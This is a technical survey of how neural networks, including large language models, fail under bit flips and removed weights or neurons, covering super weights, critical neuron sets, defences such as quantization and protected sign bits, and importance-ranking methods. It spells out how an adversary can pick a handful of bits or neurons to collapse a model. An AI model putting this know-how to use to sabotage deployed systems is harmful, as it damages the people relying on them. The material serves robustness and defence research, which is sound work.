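One defence against exponent flips is to limit each neuron's output. The 2017 theorem assumes such a limit for Byzantine neurons, and Hong and colleagues built one into real networks. In AlexNet, capping every neuron's output at 6 lowered the share of vulnerable weights from 47% to 2.8%, but also lowered accuracy from 57% to 40%. Setting each layer's cap at the highest value seen in normal use preserved accuracy and left 5.3% of the weights vulnerable. The same method worked less well for VGG16, leaving 12% vulnerable.

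Another defence is to store weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent bits to flip. In a small digit-recognition network, this reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 49% to zero.

Quantized networks usually keep a few numbers at higher precision. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that flips in these numbers do the most damage. In ResNet18, one random flip among the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a flip among the ordinary weights. The ordinary weights hold up to 99.8% of the bits in the image networks they studied, so a random flip may hit a high-precision number only once in 500 tries, whereas an adversary can target those numbers every time.

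Three defences that limit the effect of other faults failed against chosen sign flips in the tests by Galil and colleagues:

- **Reducing each weight to +1 or −1.** Such a weight can't explode, but a flip still reverses it. Ten flips cost a ResNet-18 of this type 96.5% of its accuracy.
- **Scaling the stored weights.** The computer stores c·w instead of w and divides by c before use, which shrinks any error added to the stored number. A sign flip turns c·w into −c·w, and dividing by c gives −w, as if there were no defence.
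- **Storing each weight as a longer code.** The decoder replaces a damaged code with the nearest valid one, which corrects small random errors. An adversary can change enough bits to reach a valid code for a weight of the opposite sign, and the decoder then accepts it.

### Protecting one weight in a hundred

Since only a few sign bits are critical, Galil and colleagues propose protecting those and leaving the rest alone. A designer can use the adversary's own ranking to find them, and then store extra copies or add an error-correcting code. They tested this against an older attack that uses real images to search for the most damaging bits. The table gives the average percentage of accuracy lost when the attack may flip up to ten bits:

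| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9 | 39.1 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3 | 40.5 | 0.2 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 44.3 |

For ResNet-50, the middle column corresponds to protecting only about 250 weights. Galil and colleagues write that protecting 1% of the weights stops the attack on every network they tried, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy.

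In a second test, sixteen fragile networks received 100,000 random sign flips. Protecting 1% to 20% of the sign bits, starting with those of the largest weights, greatly reduced the damage, but protecting a random 20% hardly helped. The random choice left about four-fifths of the critical bits exposed.

Copying a bit gives it only limited protection, although these figures assume that an adversary cannot change protected bits at all. If a bit is stored as three copies and read by majority vote, flipping two of them changes the result, so ten flips can reverse the signs of five protected weights. Surviving any f flips takes 2f + 1 copies, which is also the number of machines needed to report a fact reliably when f of them may be Byzantine. Surviving ten flips therefore takes 21 copies. Keeping 21 copies of 1% of the sign bits in a network with 32-bit weights adds only about 0.6% to its memory.

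The weights outside the protected set also need testing. An adversary that knows which bits have copies will look for the most damaging bits among the rest, and the ranking may have missed some of these. In some networks the two versions of the rule select very different bits, so protecting only one version's selections may leave the other's exposed.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, avoid the extra memory by hiding an error-correcting code inside the weights and concentrating it on the most sensitive ones. A secret key scatters the code so that an adversary can't easily overwhelm one part of it. Earlier codes of this kind typically handled errors in at most 6% of the bits and didn't secure the code itself. Rahaman and colleagues report that their version exactly corrects the flips made by two published attacks, and that checking the weights as they load adds 0.41% to the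 area of the chip they designed.

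## Language models that collapse when a few neurons or weights are removed

Removing a weight amounts to crashing its connection, and is usually a milder fault than flipping one of the weight's bits. Yet *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that stop producing readable text when a single weight, called a super weight, is removed.

### One weight in Llama-7B

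Llama-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. The list passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds its results to the list instead of replacing it. Every layer contains a feed-forward network that expands the list to 11,008 numbers and then compresses it back to 4,096. All the super weights Yu and colleagues found are in this compression step, called the down-projection, and most are in early layers.

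One experiment compared removing Llama-7B's super weight with removing its 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
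|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

Guessing could account for most of the remaining 35%, since six of the seven tests are multiple choice and guessing would score about 29% overall. On the seventh test, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

A single run of the model is enough to find a candidate. In the down-projection, output number j is the sum

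y_j = w_j1 x_1 + w_j2 x_2 + … ,

where the x's are the inputs. If one input x_k and its weight w_jk are both far larger than the others, their product makes up nearly the whole sum. A spike at input k together with a spike at output j therefore points to the weight w_jk. In layer 2 of Llama-7B, the spikes are at input 7,003 and output 3,968. Yu and colleagues set the weight they find to 0 and repeat the search until the spikes have mostly disappeared. Most of their models had at most three super weights, and the highest number was six.

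The threshold for a spike varies between models. *Float8@2bits* (2026) uses this test to choose layers that need gentler compression, setting the threshold by hand at 50 for Llama models and 200 for Qwen3. Some models may have no super weight, since *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that removing the largest weights did no harm in two newer models.

The super weight produces one enormous number, the super activation. Because each layer adds to the list, this number keeps the same position and size through the later layers, whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the super activation, the model regained only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways. Removing it visibly affects how the model predicts common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a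 probability of 81%, but without the super weight its top choice was "the", at 9%.

### Ranking neurons by their response to noise

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, removed neurons instead of single weights. They define a neuron as one number in the output of a component such as the down-projection, so setting a neuron to 0 disables a whole row of weights. In Llama-7B, for example, removing output 3,968 of the layer-2 down-projection would disable the super weight and the 11,007 other weights in its row.

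Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and record every neuron's output.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens and run the model again. Do this 100 times and rank the neurons by how much their outputs change on average.
3. Remove the top neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until perplexity on the passage has risen at least tenfold.

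They applied it to 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The table gives the number of neurons removed and the effect on a larger sample of Wikipedia text:

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
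| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.2 | 95,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.4 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

Six of the 21 models failed after losing three neurons, and the median model failed after losing five. Size made no clear difference, since the smallest and largest models both failed after losing three. The two models that needed the most removals were Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, which DeepSeek built by training Qwen2.5-32B on a larger model's answers.

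The damage varied enormously between models. Gemma-7B's perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude, a figure the paper's abstract wrongly attributes to a 72B model. Qwen2.5-72B's perplexity rose about 2,200-fold. A model that gave each of 150,000 possible tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 150,000. Gemma-7B did far worse than that, which means it gave the correct tokens almost no probability. Qwen2.5-32B still did much better than uniform guessing after losing 45 neurons. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise in perplexity for this model instead of a tenfold one, removing 1,000 neurons wasn't enough.

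After the removals, three models of about 70 billion weights scored exactly zero on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Guessing on a multiple-choice test would score above zero, so the zeros reflect a failure to produce readable answers and don't show that the models lost all their knowledge.

The number of neurons removed is more informative than the share, because papers count a model's total neurons differently. Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model, and their percentages imply about 226 million in Llama-3-8B. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) count only 1.25 million in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size and design.

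An adversary can choose which neurons to remove without seeing the input. For one 70B model, Qin and colleagues found the same three neurons with 16 texts in five languages. Removing the seven neurons they found in Llama-3.3-70B also made two earlier Llama models collapse, so an adversary could study a public model and attack a private one derived from it.

### Harmless in threes, fatal in fours

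In two small models, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four neurons they had found. The table shows the highest perplexity for each number of removals:

| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, the perplexity increases from removing each of the four neurons alone add up to 1.6. If the effects were additive, removing all four together would give a perplexity of 19.6, but the actual figure is about 80,000 times as high. Testing the neurons one at a time would have made all four look nearly irrelevant.

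Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining neurons compensate until too few are left. Qiu's talk *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* points to a possible mechanism. Before each step, many models normalize a token's list of numbers by dividing it by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared value). Qiu proposes that a few huge values serve to scale down all the others by increasing this divisor.

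Suppose four of a token's 4,096 numbers are 1,000 and the rest are 1. The root mean square is about 31, so normalization shrinks the ordinary numbers to about 0.03. Removing one, two or three of the huge numbers makes the ordinary numbers 1.2, 1.4 or 2 times as large after normalization. Removing all four makes them 31 times as large, so the later layers receive values far outside their usual range.

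Another of Qin and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They multiplied the outputs of the seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B by various factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 (removed) | 3,850,230 |
| −1 (sign reversed) | 25.8 |

Reversing the signs of these neurons' outputs did far less harm than removing the neurons, as a crash would. The root mean square uses squared values, so a huge negative number scales down the others as much as a huge positive one. By contrast, reversing a single weight usually changes the output more than removing it.

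Some of their other results seem to count against the explanation. They report that normalization values did not change at all after the removals, which is hard to believe when the model's output changed completely. They may have measured the layers' fixed settings instead. They also found that the model still collapsed when they switched off normalization in one layer at a time, but the other layers continued to normalize.

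### Why the true minimum may be smaller

Qin and colleagues' search finds how many neurons the adversary must remove from the top of a fixed list. They call it greedy, but it never recalculates the ranking after a removal. If removing the neurons ranked 1st, 2nd and 45th is enough to make the model collapse, the search still removes the 42 ranked between 2nd and 45th. The 45 neurons for Qwen2.5-32B are therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest fatal set, which may be much smaller.

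Testing all combinations of those four neurons doesn't settle this either, because it shows only that no three of them are enough, and three neurons elsewhere in the model might be. By the count Ji and colleagues use, an 8B model has about 3 × 10¹⁷ sets of three neurons, and no efficient method is known for finding the worst set in general. For Llama-7B, though, the smallest number of weights is known to be one, since no set can be smaller.

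The choice of ranking also matters. In three models of about 70 billion weights, Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 neurons ranked by the size of their outputs, and perplexity rose only modestly. They got a similar result when they ranked neurons by how strongly small changes in them affected the error. Someone who tried only these two rankings might have concluded that the models were robust.

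### Failures that perplexity misses

Ji and colleagues looked for neurons that were highly active across different kinds of tasks. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and several languages, and selected the neurons whose activity ranked near the top of their component on all four. They then removed a growing share of these neurons.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 90 specific neurons reduced the scores on four tests to zero. Removing 90 random neurons lowered general-knowledge accuracy only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Holding those specific neurons at their average output did as much damage as setting them to 0, so the model needs their exact values from token to token.

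After losing 126 neurons, Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four tests, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. A search that requires a tenfold rise in perplexity would have classified this removal as harmless. An adversary trying to make the model fail at useful tasks should therefore measure performance on those tasks directly.

In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed ten of the roughly 15,700 experts in DeepSeek-R1. The model's average score on five difficult tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%, while its perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2. Removing ten random experts left the average score at 75.5%.

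Su and colleagues traced the failure to attention, the part of each layer in which a token collects information from earlier tokens. The shares it takes from them must add up to 100%, so when no earlier token is relevant, most of the share typically goes to the first token, called an attention sink. The critical experts produce the huge values that mark this token. Removing these experts eliminates the sinks, and tokens then collect information that they would normally leave out.

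### Five neurons or 1,200

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tested two models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. Each combines a vision component with a language model of about 7 billion weights. When they removed neurons from the step that expands the list of numbers, LLaVA collapsed after losing the same five neurons for all ten categories of image. InstructBLIP collapsed after losing between 1,200 neurons, for photographs of cars, and 10,600, for trains. In the down-projection, LLaVA collapsed after losing four neurons and InstructBLIP after losing 1,000 to 14,400.

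The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons differently in the two models. For LLaVA they used only the size of each neuron's output. For InstructBLIP they multiplied that size by the neuron's estimated effect on the error, and they removed neurons in steps of 100. They acknowledge that the sets they found may not be the smallest.

InstructBLIP's language model gives another reason for doubt, because it is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, the model that Yu and colleagues ruined by removing one weight. They found that fine-tuning left super weights in the same place in the models they checked. If that holds for InstructBLIP, removing a single neuron, output 3,968 of the layer-2 down-projection, might be enough to ruin it. LLaVA's language model comes from Llama 2 7B, which has its super weight in layer 1, and two of LLaVA's four critical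 down-projection neurons are in that layer.

InstructBLIP's figure is also higher because collapse was counted only when perplexity rose tenfold within a single step and the text stopped matching the image. On the car photographs, the descriptions already matched poorly and contained meaningless words before the 1,200th removal.

InstructBLIP is also fragile in the component that passes information from the image to the language model. Removing 30 to 150 of the 9,216 neurons there was enough to make its descriptions stop matching the images, although perplexity rose only two- or threefold. LLaVA's descriptions stopped matching the images only after it lost 61% to 97% of the neurons in its corresponding component. InstructBLIP therefore seems more robust than LLaVA if failure means producing gibberish, but more fragile if it means describing the wrong thing.

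### Three experts or half of them

Pruning, the removal of a model's least useful parts, does little harm to language models. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports little loss after removing 30% to 50% of several models. But the researchers then trained the shortened models for a simpler task, turning text into numbers that represent its meaning, so this is weaker evidence about models that must keep writing without further training.

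*Less Token, More Signal* describes a method that removes half of Qwen3-30B's experts with minimal loss of performance. But when Su and colleagues removed only three of the model's 6,144 experts, it began to repeat itself, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 90% to 42%. The two results are compatible because engineers who prune a model try to keep the experts that an adversary would remove. If they removed half of the experts at random, they would lose at least one of the three that Su and colleagues removed about seven times in eight.

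A model can do without much of what even its useful experts contain. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* finds that a few channels carry most of an expert's information. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) removed only one weight from each of Qwen3's three critical experts, and the model then produced nonsense. The damaged model still did better than guessing on a multiple-choice test that compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, so some of its knowledge had survived. Qwen3 also fails after two well-chosen sign flips.

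The other mixture-of-experts models that Wesel tested still wrote coherently without their candidate super weights. Wesel suggests, but did not test, that training usually spreads the work evenly among experts, while Qwen3's version of the method allows more specialization. The result covers only weights that the spike test identified. Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, lost more than a quarter of its average accuracy when Su and colleagues removed one of its 256 experts.

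The newest models in these experiments date from 2025. Outside researchers can remove neurons only from models whose weights are public, so only the developers of the leading closed models can run such tests on them.

Like dropout, a test that removes neurons at random rarely removes every member of a group that back each other up. Removing 30% of all neurons at random removes all four neurons in a particular group less than 1% of the time, so the test would almost never reveal the sudden collapse.

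## Are the heaviest components the most important ones?

An adversary can rank components by weight using only a list of the weights, and El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's worst case relies on this ranking. But Yu and colleagues point out that the weight whose removal is known to do the most damage to Llama-7B is not the largest.

### Weight times activation

In a single linear layer, a crash removes a neuron's outgoing weight multiplied by the value it was sending, so ranking neurons by weight alone is correct only if they can all send equally high values. The 2017 bound for one layer assumes they can, which is reasonable for the sigmoid.

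The outputs of ReLU neurons have no common upper bound, so a larger outgoing weight doesn't guarantee a larger contribution. Suppose neurons A and B both read an input x between 0 and 1. A outputs ReLU(4x − 1) and has an outgoing weight of 0.5, while B outputs x and has an outgoing weight of 1. At x = 1, A contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and B contributes 1. An adversary that picks the neuron with the largest outgoing weight crashes B, but crashing A can do more damage. The order also depends on the input, since B contributes more when x is between 0 and 0.5.

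### The same function with different weights

In a ReLU network, the size of a weight is partly arbitrary. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) sets out the rule: multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant added to its sum) by a positive number, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The neuron then sends a value that is larger or smaller by that factor, and the outgoing weights cancel the change exactly. Here is neuron A before and after rescaling by 0.1:

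| | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight | Value sent at x = 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A, rescaled | 0.4 | −0.1 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two versions of the network give the same output for every input, and crashing a given neuron does the same damage in both. But A's outgoing weight is half of B's in the first version and five times B's in the second, so an adversary that picks the heaviest neuron would crash B in the first and A in the second. The one-layer bound multiplies the largest outgoing weight by the largest value any neuron sends, so the rescaling raises it from 3 to 5 per crash, while the true worst case stays at 1.5.

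Sigmoid neurons don't allow this exchange, because larger incoming weights can't push their output above 1. Many language models do allow it, although they don't use ReLU. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the feed-forward step in models such as Llama, where each hidden unit outputs SiLU(p) × q. Here p and q are two weighted sums of the same inputs, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Multiplying the weights that produce q by 100 and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by 100 leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

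Super weights are among those outgoing weights, so a designer could make one a hundred times smaller without making the model depend on it any less. An adversary that sorts weights by size might then miss it, but the test for activation spikes would still find it, because the spike going into the super weight would become a hundred times larger.

### Scores that survive rescaling

In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (2024), Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues multiply the weights along each path through the network instead of considering each weight separately. Neuron A has one path from the input, with product 4 × 0.5 = 2, and one from its bias, with product −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Rescaling leaves both products unchanged.

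A theorem limits how far the output can move when weights go to zero. The limit is the total size of the destroyed paths, ignoring signs, multiplied by the largest input (or by 1 if all the inputs are smaller). In the example, the limit is 2.5 for a crash of A and 1 for a crash of B. The true maximums are 1.5 and 1, so the limits rank the two crashes correctly, but the limit for A is too high because it ignores the cancellation between A's two paths. The theorem covers most standard image networks but not attention, so it doesn't apply to language models.

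In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) measured how much rescaling can change a ranking of units. One established pruning method removes the units whose outputs vary least. Asiaee applied it to a network before and after rescaling the units by factors between 0.01 and 100, which left the network's function unchanged. The units kept after rescaling overlapped with the original selection hardly more than a random selection would have. When Asiaee instead multiplied each unit's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights, rescaling did not change the selection at all.

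Variance is the right score when a removed unit keeps sending its average output. A crashed neuron sends 0, so its score uses the average squared output instead. The difference can matter, because Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average output harmed the network more than setting them to 0.

### Harmless alone, fatal together

Even a perfect score for single neurons can miss the worst pair. Suppose neurons a and b both send 1 when a picture contains a certain feature, and later neurons compute

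1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

The result is 1 when both neurons work. If one crashes, the result is 1 − ReLU(0), which is still 1. If both crash, the result is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, and the network no longer detects the feature. Testing the neurons one at a time would give each a score of zero. Measuring how the result responds to a small change in either neuron would also give zero, because the result is flat when both are working.

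This can't happen in a single linear layer with positive weights, where removing a component always reduces the output by that component's full contribution. It requires a later step that discards part of its input, and deep networks have many such steps. It did happen in Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the four neurons did little harm until all of them were gone.

Redundancy has already misled researchers who looked for important neurons. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested another plausible shortcut, which was to look for units that respond to one class of image. They scored each unit by

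(m − r) / (m + r),

where m is its average activity for its favourite class and r is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. In networks trained on MNIST, this score had almost no relation to the damage from removing the unit (a rank correlation of 0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective units tended to matter less (−0.428).

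These tests removed one unit at a time. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), another team got the same result with single removals, but when it removed increasing numbers of units together, it found signs that selective units do help. The paper suggests that reliance on single removals could explain why studies of selectivity had reached conflicting conclusions.

### The heaviest tenth of the weights

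Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, directly tested whether larger weights are more important. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so removing one cuts one connection and leaves the rest of the actual neuron working. They studied LeNet-5, a small early image network, and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

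The first experiment ranked weights by how much accuracy fell when each was set to zero on its own. The top tenth of this ranking and the heaviest tenth of the weights shared at most slightly more than 25% of their members. Two unrelated rankings would share 10%, so weight size carries some information, but choosing the heaviest weights misses about three-quarters of those that matter most by this measure.

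The figure probably understates the connection in the larger networks. Chen and colleagues had about 6,000 test images for each dataset, so accuracy could take only about 6,000 values, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. A great many weights must therefore tie in their measured effect on accuracy, and which of them reach the top tenth is a matter of chance. They acknowledge that removing a single weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, and consider the overlap most reliable for LeNet.

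As a group, the heaviest weights matter more than the others. Adding the same small amount to every weight in the heaviest tenth of ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points. The same change lowered accuracy by 15 points when applied to the second-heaviest tenth, 6 points for a random tenth, and 1 point for the lightest tenth. Multiplying the weights instead gave an even larger contrast, but that comparison is less fair because multiplying changes large weights more.

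One exception was a ResNet-18 trained on Mini-ImageNet. When Chen and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the heaviest tenth of its weights, accuracy fell by 16 points, but doing the same to each of three lighter tenths lowered it by exactly 21.37 points. Three identical results are more likely to come from an error or a floor effect than from a real sensitivity to those weights. Chen and colleagues don't treat the harm from light weights as established either.

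In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues tested which losses a network can repair. They set one tenth of the weights permanently to zero and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the training images. Both ResNets recovered from losing any tenth except the heaviest. Without the heaviest tenth, they stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is what guessing among ten classes would achieve. The paper's abstract gives a much milder accuracy loss of 10% to 20%.

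Chen and colleagues then divided the heaviest tenth into smaller bands. Losing a narrow band around the top 0.1% caused the lasting damage, and the ResNets recovered almost completely from losing any other band. In ResNet-18, 0.1% is about 11,000 weights, so this is a much larger target than a super weight.

Accuracy after retraining does not measure the immediate damage from a crash, because a network may collapse at once after losing weights that it could learn to replace. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's flight controller, for example, has no time to learn. Retraining can hide much of this damage. After Asiaee pruned the last feed-forward block of a small image transformer and retrained it, the transformer's accuracy was within 0.7 points of the original 84.6%, even when the removed units were chosen at random.

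### Adding activations and gradients

Engineers who prune language models need to find the weights that matter least, and weight size alone is a poor guide. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the values it receives. The same product determines the loss in a linear layer. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output, so rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change which weights it removes.

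Other methods use the gradient, which measures how steeply the model's error changes as a weight changes. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares several methods by removing half the weights of four models. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Method | What it uses | Llama-7B | Llama-13B | Llama-30B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
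| Magnitude | weight size | 17.3 | 20.1 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Wanda | size and activation | 7.3 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| GBLM-Pruner | gradients as well | 7.2 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Pruner-Zero | size and gradient | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from switching from magnitude to Wanda, and gradients add a little more. The gain from Wanda may not all be due to activations, because Wanda also changes which weights are compared with each other. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between the last three methods are less certain than the large gap between them and magnitude.

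An adversary needs the other end of the ranking. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight w by

−w × (gradient of the error with respect to w).

Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so the score is a straight-line estimate of how much the error would rise. A weight of 2 with a gradient of −0.01 scores 0.02, and a weight of 0.001 with a gradient of −50 scores 0.05. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.4 scores highest, at 0.2, although it ranks second by both size and gradient. Multiplying a weight by 10 divides its gradient by 10, so rescaling can change a ranking by gradient alone as easily as one by size, but it doesn't affect the score.

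Datta and colleagues set about 1,500 of Llama-3.2-3B's weights, or one in two million, to zero, choosing those with extreme scores. Performance fell close to zero on most of the tests, which covered coding, mathematics and common sense. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. Performance fell more slowly when they chose weights by size or gradient alone. In one example, Qwen3-4B answered a word problem by repeating the name "Greg" after losing 8,000 weights with extreme scores, but it still solved the problem after losing the 8,000 with the most extreme sizes or gradients.

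The score is better at finding sensitive weights than at predicting what happens when they are removed. A strongly negative score predicts that removing the weight will reduce the error, yet removing the weights with the lowest scores also made the models collapse. The straight-line estimate is accurate only for small changes, and setting a weight to zero changes it by 100%. Like the other scores, this one rates weights individually, so it would give zero to the two neurons that back each other up.

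Datta and colleagues also used the score to decide which weights to protect from compression. They stored 5% or 10% of the weight groups in Llama-3.2-3B at 16 bits and compressed the rest to 4 bits. When they chose the protected groups by weight size, the model solved 29.7% of coding problems on average, hardly better than the 29.2% for a random choice. When they used their score, the model solved 35.2%, although an older method based on the curvature of the error reached 34.8%. In Gemma-3-12B, all the methods were within about one percentage point of each other.

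### Super weights in ten models

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian and colleagues checked super weights in ten models. For five models, they used the positions that Yu and colleagues had found by looking for activation spikes. For the other five, they removed the two largest weights in the down-projections.

| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
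|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | published position | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | published position | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | published position | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | published position | 1 | 8.1 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | published position | 3 | 7.4 | infinite |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | size | 2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | size | 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | size | 2 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
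| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | size | 2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | size | 2 | 24.1 | 24.0 |

The first half of the table strongly supports the original finding. (The 2024 paper's list of positions doesn't include Llama-3-8B, so the three positions for that model must come from somewhere else.) The second half shows that a very large weight can be useless. Removing the largest weights in the Qwen model changed nothing, even though they are about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

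But both the models and the method of choosing weights changed between the two halves, so the second half doesn't show that these five models lack critical weights. A fair comparison would apply both methods to all ten models. Size is a poor guide even in Llama-7B, where a super weight exists. Subramanian and colleagues note that the spike test may find critical positions that a ranking by size misses.

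Other experiments did find critical components in two of the five models. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B both collapsed when Qin and colleagues removed four neurons from each, and Llama-3.2-3B also failed when Datta and colleagues removed 1,500 selected weights. Both experiments removed many weights, so neither shows that removing a single weight is enough.

Mao and colleagues' study of Llama-3.2-1B suggests where to look for one. In the model's second layer, the feed-forward step turns a moderate input into a very large output. For the first token of one text, input number 894 was 8.8 and all the others were below 2 in absolute value, yet the step's largest outputs were around 400. When they fed the step random numbers, it produced such spikes if the largest number was at position 894, but not at either of the two other positions they tried.

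The cause is the product SiLU(p) × q. When one input x is much larger than the rest, p and q both grow in proportion to x, so the product grows with x² in units where x has a positive weight in p. In this model, the weights on input 894 make hidden unit 1,417 respond far more strongly than the other 8,191. Its few large outgoing weights therefore multiply a much larger value than weights of the same size elsewhere do. These are the obvious candidates for a super weight, but Mao and colleagues didn't test the model without them.

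Some models may have no single critical weight. Wesel found none in most of the mixture-of-experts models, but the spike test was less reliable on those models. Some spikes appeared only with Yu and colleagues' demonstration prompt and disappeared in an average over 100 varied prompts. But in OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weight positions that produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts they tried.

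Removing the candidates from the mixture-of-experts models also left large spikes behind, at either the input or the output of a down-projection but never at both. Wesel suspects that these spikes originate in a part of the model that the test doesn't cover.
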